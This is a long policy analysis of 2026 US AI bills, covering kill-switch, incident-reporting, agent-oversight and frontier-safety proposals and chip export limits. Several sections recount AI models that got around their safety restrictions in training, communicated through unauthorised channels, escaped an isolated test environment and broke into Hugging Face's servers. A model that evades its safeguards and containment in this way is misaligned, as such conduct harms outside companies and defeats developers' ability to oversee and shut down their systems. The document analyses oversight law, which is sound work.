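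A dispute in June probably did more to shape the bill than the July incident. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department put export controls on two models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and had to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls within weeks. Lieu cited both events in the bill's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), and complained that the department had been forced to use an export law "awkwardly". A power to order a company to withdraw a model would have dealt directly with the problem in June, but it is less obviously a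 remedy for what happened in July.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, valued at US market prices for cloud computing. A company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could change as computing gets cheaper.

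Within the same 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. It would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow the system, disable one capability, or restore an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that learned of a "covered incident" would have 15 days to report it.

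The bill also gives the secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power. After consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary may determine that a covered incident has occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model and its records and warn users where practicable. The department must then verify that the company has obeyed and must report the order to Congress.

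A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it has to obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Violations of the Act can cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days do not count.

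### Would the Act have covered the incident?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The models began getting around their restrictions during training in May. They broke into Hugging Face around 11 July, and a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The table compares these facts with the bill's definitions.

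| What the bill requires | What happened | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million of computing power | OpenAI gave no cost, but described the research model as comparable in scale to Sol | Probably |
| The company offers the technology to others | It offered Sol, but not the research model | Depends on the reading |
| $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | OpenAI earns far more than that in total, but the research model earned nothing | Depends on the reading |
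| The event is outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | It began in a test and reached another company's servers | Disputed |
| One of four kinds of event: | | |
| (a) interference with a lawful shutdown instruction | OpenAI's timeline shows none | No |
| (b) at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Nobody died, and the models obtained limited private data | Almost certainly not |
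| (c) concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | The models communicated through unauthorised channels, which may or may not amount to concealment | Possibly |
| (d) loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer did not intend | The models got around safety restrictions, and some stopped working on their assigned tasks | Probably |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) summarises the bill as covering systems offered to third parties, which would leave out the research model. The text can be read more broadly, because the requirement to offer a system to others and the revenue test are part of the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system contains only the computing test. The shutdown duty extends to "a covered technology of such covered entity", so if OpenAI qualifies because of an older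 product, its unreleased models may be covered too.

Under the narrower reading, in which a single model has to meet every test, the Act could not apply before 2027 to a model that went on sale in March 2026, because that model had no revenue in 2025. By 2027 its developer would probably be selling something newer. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that result in a bill about the most powerful systems. Homeland Security could settle which reading applies in its first rule, because the bill lets it update both definitions.

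The exclusion for tests is a bigger problem because it is part of the definition of a covered incident, which the department has no express power to update. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said the break-in occurred "during an internal evaluation". If that description is enough to trigger the exclusion, the bill does not cover the event its sponsors used to promote it.

There is a good argument for the opposite reading. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment", but OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. The models had therefore gone outside the test when they attacked a real company, even though the test was still running. The exclusion is probably meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without filing an emergency report each time, and that reason does not apply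 once the behaviour affects an outsider.

This argument is weakest on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. The wider reading seems better, but a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would contest it. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test would remove the doubt.

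The exclusion does not clearly cover what happened in May and June, which was during training rather than testing. In late May an OpenAI team noticed models communicating with one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. If that counted as a loss of control, the company's report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. Such an early warning is the most useful thing the Act could have produced. But the OpenAI leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the models' communication was, so the company would probably not have recognised it as an incident in time to meet the deadline.

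The sponsors' announcement comes closest to explaining what the bill would cover. It says the bill addresses the problems caused by both recent incidents, as well as future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". The sponsors blame Sol for the break-in and do not mention the research model, so they seem to have been thinking of products already in use. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the bill would cover a breach that began in internal testing, and reported no reply from the sponsors.

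Even if the Act had applied, an emergency order would have come too late. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time OpenAI traced it to its own models, and OpenAI shut down the research model without an order. OpenAI had a working off switch but did not know for more than a week that it needed to use it, and the bill does not require developers to monitor or contain a model during a test. In this respect the bill resembles the 1,500-hour rule, which required flight hours that both Colgan pilots already had.

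### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran had introduced a narrower bill that fits the incident better on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report certain events and capabilities to the department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred. The bill has no revenue test and could also cover models that are not on sale.

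Under this bill, a developer must report, among other things, a model that tries to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems. It too has an exclusion for tests, but a much narrower one, which applies only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was the sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside an isolated environment, not an escape or an attack on an outside company, so the exclusion should not apply.

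Two other clauses might have applied to the incident. One requires developers to report capabilities that could materially help someone carry out serious cyberattacks, and makes no exception for tests. The other covers near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck or a third party prevented it. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion, so any serious harm they averted could count. OpenAI would have had until early June to report what its team saw in May, and until about 27 July to report the break-in.

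The reports would be confidential. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders and certain committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and governments could not use its contents to regulate or punish that developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent serious harm, and plaintiffs could prove their case with evidence from other sources. These protections should make companies more candid, but they could also keep a regulator from writing a rule about a problem for the company that reported it.

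The bill also delegates heavily to Commerce. No company would have to report anything until the department had set the thresholds, and unlike the 2010 aviation law, the bill has no fallback if the deadline is missed. The clause on cyberattack capabilities may be too broad, since nearly every new frontier model could fall under it. Commerce might then have to find a report like OpenAI's among many routine ones. The penalty for violations is up to $2 million a day.

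### Guidance on agents, and a proposal on containment

The Stop Rogue AI Act requires the least of AI developers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it in early September. It deals with AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and says that most organisations cannot tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their networks.

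The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish, within a year, guidance on how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built them, monitor them and cut off their access. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors and agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. In its statement of support, the security company Palo Alto Networks called the bill the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act". That more sober name describes the contents better and suggests that the sponsors chose the current title late.

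An inventory would not have helped OpenAI much, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. Advice on monitoring and tamper-proof logs would have been more relevant, but OpenAI could have ignored it unless a federal contract required the company to follow it. Hugging Face might have used such advice to detect the intruders earlier, though it found them without that help.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, made the proposal that best matches the failure. In August he said he wanted to add explicit guidelines on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a larger bill on the oversight of frontier developers, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill already encouraged companies to involve outside experts. Subramanyam assumed these experts would check containment, but he wanted the text to say so. He hoped a committee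 would take up the bill in September.

A containment duty would apply before anyone was harmed and would not depend on what counts as an incident, but it would be hard to write. OpenAI believed its test environment was highly isolated, and the models got out through a flaw nobody had known about. A company could have met a fixed list of required barriers and still suffered the same breach, so the guidelines would also have to require companies to watch for escapes and stop a test quickly.

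### Supporters, industry and critics

Most of the Kill Switch Act's declared supporters campaign for AI safety rules. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The idea is popular, but the poll doesn't show whether voters would approve of this bill's definitions or of giving the emergency power to Homeland Security.

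OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the bill, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. LaCasse lists four parts of the company's strategy, none of which is a government shutdown power. Hugging Face's AI policy manager, Ian Reynolds, has asked for standardised incident disclosure, which is closer to Moran's reporting bill than to a kill switch.

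The Stop Rogue AI Act has more support from business. Palo Alto Networks, the domain registrar GoDaddy and Infoblox, which specialises in the internet's domain name system, endorsed it. They may well gain customers from it, since they sell products for securing networks or identifying what is on them. Infoblox praised the bill for promoting standards that build on the domain name system.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the main case against the Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He said that OpenAI's system had done what it was directed to do. He doubted that the government could use the power fast enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and he expected officials to misuse it or create unforeseen problems. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing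 to do better.

Thierer's description of the incident is only partly right, because OpenAI told its models to hack but did not tell them to hack Hugging Face. A developer could still use the same argument to avoid the Act, by saying that it intended the model's goal and failed to foresee only the method, so there was no loss of control. The Act's examples of loss of control weaken that defence, since they include changing safety restrictions without permission.

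The July timeline supports his point about speed. The warning about a false baseline is less persuasive, because being able to turn off one's own system is such a basic requirement that few companies would do less once Congress made it law.

The June dispute partly supports the fear of misuse, but it also shows that the government can already force a model off the market without finding that an incident occurred. The bill would add a consultation, a proportionality test and a report to Congress, but leave the export power in place. The secretary who issued an order would also decide the first appeal against it. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires a minimum level of harm, so a secretary could base an order on a minor case of concealment, and the company would have to argue afterwards that the order was disproportionate.

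A "kill switch" law may also have a side effect abroad. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, because foreign governments were worried about Washington's control over models they use. A full shutdown order would cut off customers in every country, and a statute with that name would make the diplomats' task harder.

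### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the lame duck session, before the new Congress starts on 3 January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, but Republicans set the House's agenda until January. If the bill has not passed by 3 January, it dies and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

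Moran's reporting bill went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce, and had no cosponsors as of July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Neither it nor the Stop Rogue AI Act appears to have moved since. If Congress passed both of Moran's bills as they stand, a developer might have to report the same break-in to Commerce within seven days and to Homeland Security within 15, under two different definitions of an incident. Someone would have to reconcile the texts, and no single committee is responsible for both.

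The fastest route into law would be a rider on a must-pass bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress are already trying to add stricter export controls on AI chips to the year-end defence bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas gaining support in both parties, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, and the president can veto a bill that the new Democratic majorities pass.

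Lieu is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. A new version of the Kill Switch Act could draw on OpenAI's technical report and on an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. Both appeared on 26 August, almost five weeks after Lieu introduced the first version.

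## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The omnibus bill combined safety rules for frontier developers with measures on schools, jobs, cybersecurity and research, and it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The sponsors later split up the draft, and its safety rules became a targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act.

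### The alarm over Mythos

The draft followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and no accident prompted it. Bullock (2026), who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had moved her to join him.

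Much of the bill's text predated the alarm over Mythos. Obernolte had said in January that he would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions copied California's frontier AI law almost word for word. Mythos therefore seems to have affected who sponsored the bill more than what it contained.

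### Four titles

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a wide-ranging draft. Its first title covered frontier AI, financial fraud and the impersonation of federal officials. The draft would have made CAISI a regulator in charge of licensed auditors, with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029.

The second title covered education and work, including scholarships, AI centres at community colleges and better labour-market data. Employers would have had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate how many of the job losses AI caused, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The third title would have extended through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt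 States for 3 Years* (2026). The fourth covered research, including shared computing resources for scientists and liquid cooling.

Many of these sections would have placed no obligations on companies, because they called for studies, forecasts, prizes or voluntary reporting. A section on free speech, for example, would only have ordered a study of how officials pressure AI companies over content. The draft was very broad, but most of its effect would have come from the rules for frontier developers, the layoff notices and the limits on states.

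The extra titles also won less support than such additions often do. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the draft despite its many sections on workers, because it would have stopped states from regulating AI development. The omnibus bills Krutz describes have a core that most members accept, but this draft's core included its most disputed provision.

### Eleven bills instead of one

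The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bullock noted that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders, who usually coordinate such bills. The sponsors therefore split most of the draft into eleven bills and put the frontier safety rules in a separate one.

It is unclear how many of the eleven bills have cleared committee. Saxena first reports that the House Science Committee passed all of them in July, but then explains that each bill went to the committee responsible for its subject and that the Science Committee passed the ones assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by 17 September.

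That day Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. This plan would have created an omnibus bill after the committees finished their work, and members who disliked one part would have had to weigh it against the rest. The day before, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

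A December vote now looks unlikely. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after 23 July, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In November, the two sponsors stopped agreeing on its text. The bills face the same 3 January deadline as the Kill Switch Act.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. One of them, Scott Peters, called it "a targeted bill" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is 74 pages long, but the description fits because nearly all of it concerns catastrophic risk from frontier models. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's incident, but the sponsors had been revising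 the text since June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Level | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
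| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed organisation for continuous assessment |

The lowest level has no revenue test, so a start-up with no revenue would have duties as soon as it began a large enough training run. But the two higher levels set minimums for both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would remain at the lowest level, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

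Commerce could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the department to consider more efficient algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. That is a reason to lower the computing threshold. Because Commerce could not do so, the bill might over time cover fewer of the models it was written for, whereas changing technology widened the scope of the Video Privacy Protection Act.

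### Publication and audits

By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer would have to publish the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

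A large developer would have to describe in its safety framework how it finds such risks, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It could black out trade secrets and security details, but it would have to explain why and send Commerce the full version. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its framework.

Under the bill, independent verification organisations licensed by Commerce would judge whether the very large companies' frameworks were any good, which that audit would not do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* treats these organisations as the core of the bill. The verifiers would have access to a company's staff, systems and unedited records, and would report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any weakness,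 and the verifier would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate.

The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a $100 billion disaster. At a 1 percent chance of disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes, but at 20 percent the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody yet knows how to measure well, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

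Each company would also choose its own verifier. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for work will compete to cause them the least trouble, unless a regulator supervises them closely. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to prove their independence from the industry, and Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. GAO would report on the market every year. But plaintiffs could sue a verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main check on a lenient verifier would therefore be Commerce's willingness to revoke its licence.

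The timetable also has a gap, which is serious given the delays under the Dodd-Frank Act. Companies would have to publish frameworks and hire yearly auditors within a year of enactment, whatever Commerce did. But the strictest duty in the bill, hiring a verifier, would begin only a year after Commerce had licensed the first one able to take on the work. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing a licence, so the duty would never start if the department licensed nobody.

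### Incidents and emergency orders

A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the deception category has an exception for tests. The July break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that phrase. It would not have mattered that OpenAI was testing a model it never meant to release.

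Section 8 would let the secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time. The first order could last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

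The company would have no general right to go to court during the first 45 days. A court could hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional, but it could not review the secretary's reasons until the final order, even if the company's main product was offline in the meantime.

The word "imminent" also restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster, and an imminent one as "present or impending." Under a literal reading, a risk that exists today is "present" even if the disaster is years away. The sponsors probably meant something narrower, and the definition should require the harm itself to be close.

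Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, though it might not have prevented them, since the government could have given a different reason, such as a foreign intelligence threat. Section 8 would probably conflict with the shutdown power that the Kill Switch Act gives to Homeland Security.

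### Section 9(b) and the states

The June draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and reporting incidents to government. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws such as those on fraud.

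The three areas correspond to duties that the bill would create at the federal level, but those duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations, while section 9(b) protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a company trained a small model that was dangerous in biology, the bill would require nothing of the company, and no state could make it disclose the risk.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, or only those that states add after the bill passes. Under the second reading, the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would survive. The sponsors evidently intend the first reading, since Trahan's office said the bill would federalise those laws, but a state could litigate the point for years.

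Finally, like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the bill has no clause about what happens if a court strikes down part of it. If a court held that the publication duties violated freedom of speech, it might leave section 9(b) in force, and then neither the federal government nor the states could require the disclosures.

### What changed when the draft was split

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
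| Smallest company covered | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | No revenue test |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Limits on state law | Any law specifically regulating model development | Three areas |
| Expiry | Three years for the audit duties and the limits on states | None |
| Employees who report violations | Protection from retaliation | None |
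| Money | $100 million a year for CAISI | Company fees, for the register only |

The safety rules became stronger in several ways when they were no longer in the same bill as school grants. The sponsors also had seven weeks of comments to work from and did not have to rewrite the other titles first.

The loss of the whistleblower section is harder to explain. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public, including an employee, could report a safety incident to Commerce in confidence. But the bill would add no protection from dismissal for that employee, and it creates no such channel for reporting that a company was ignoring its own framework.

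The section was not very strong to begin with. Bullock points out that it protected only people who reported violations of federal law, and that state laws often protect these people already. A separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect employees who warn an agency about a serious danger that breaks no law. Such dangers are likely in a field with few rules, so Grassley's version would add more protection.

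The June draft's audit duties and limits on states would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). This gave each side a reason to renegotiate, since companies would lose their protection from state laws when the public lost the audits. The FRONTIER Act makes both the audit duties and the limits on states permanent. Its limits are much narrower, but states would have no expiration date to wait for.

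### Preemption as the price of passage

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws offered the states' defenders almost nothing in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump called for a single federal standard that November and issued an executive order in December. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that even with all three branches of government involved, preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. The June draft offered one, with federal safety rules in exchange for limits on states.

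Industry argues that companies selling the same model everywhere should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Houchin said such a patchwork could make America fall behind China. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. S&P Global (2025) reported another trade group's estimate that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion. That estimate is of little use for judging the draft, which would have blocked far fewer laws for less than a third of the time.

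The case for one national rulebook is stronger for frontier safety than for AI in general, because only a few companies train frontier models and the state laws are already similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one frontier developer's plan to write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A developer that accepts the content of those laws must be mainly concerned about what other states might add.

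Opponents objected to the draft's preemption of state AI laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the states' floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not serve as a basis for discussion.

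Bullock's objection is more telling because he liked the rest of the draft, which he called the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. Commerce could write detailed rules and license auditors, which Illinois, for example, lacks the staff and expertise to do. Commerce could also set a minimum standard, whereas a company can comply with California's law by publishing a vague framework. He also thought the federal government should start building expertise before the need became urgent.

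He still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of its preemption clause. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. But the clause used the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption law had used, and he expected courts to apply it more widely than that. Trahan's office later confirmed part of his concern, telling Saxena that the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content, neither of which is mainly about catastrophic risk.

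The limits on states would also have been more certain than the federal protection, which depended on Commerce writing good rules. Bullock doubted that Secretary Howard Lutnick would make this a priority, but argued that a later administration could use the statute even if this one did not. That is a fair argument for passing the federal provisions, but it does not justify blocking the states while Commerce does nothing.

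By Bullock's one-for-one test, the FRONTIER Act is a large improvement. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the preemption in June, supported the bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation continued to object.

The elections of 3 November then changed what Trahan needed to offer. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline based on floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could generally enforce laws at least as protective. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours.

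Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes how the outline would also tighten the assessments. They would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and had spent $5 billion on AI development in 36 months, half the amount in the July bill. Assessors would work on site. Companies would choose them at first, but Commerce would assign them once there were enough. If a company did not fix a persistent problem, Commerce could order it to do so after holding a hearing. Having Commerce assign assessors would largely remove their incentive to please the companies they assess, and its power to order fixes would address Bullock's complaint that the June draft did not clearly require companies to act on an auditor's advice. Politico reported that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build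 new models.

Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. He had spent months seeking a Democratic partner for preemption, and a federal floor would not give companies the single rulebook they want. From January, Trahan will no longer need Republican votes in the House, but Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump can veto the bill. She may therefore have to offer Republicans another concession on state law.

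### Two other broad proposals

Like the June draft, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) is an omnibus bill. It has six titles, two more than the draft, and has not become law.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is narrower in scope but would restrict AI far more. It would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may build a very capable model if it manages the risks, but the ban would forbid such a model regardless of how the company managed them.

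The definition of a precursor would therefore matter a lot. The Reason magazine article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would make existing systems illegal. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Trahan's outline addresses the same activity through disclosure and audits, which seems more likely to attract the Republican votes any bill will need in the Senate. Sanders repeated his call for a ban in a Senate speech in early December, but his bill has not passed either.

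### Chip limits in the defence bill

The AI measures closest to becoming law in December 2026 would restrict sales to China of the chips used to train and run AI models, and of the machines used to make those chips. They would not regulate the models themselves. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the measures to the annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill.

The triggering incident was a scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after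 President Trump lobbied the board, according to Lau and colleagues. His return increased bipartisan support for tighter controls.

These bills, too, were older than the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott accepted three chip bills on 3 December 2026, after all the other lawmakers whose approval was needed had done so.

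- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.
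- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies could do this work with American permission.

The chip bills are an exception to Krutz's finding that prominent measures seldom pass as attachments, probably because both parties' leaders in the House supported adding them and the defence bill was the last good chance to pass them before the new Congress. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026) wanted the defence bill to pass without them and argued that they would harm the American chip industry. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the bills may cost it less than his argument implies, though its future sales there could be large.

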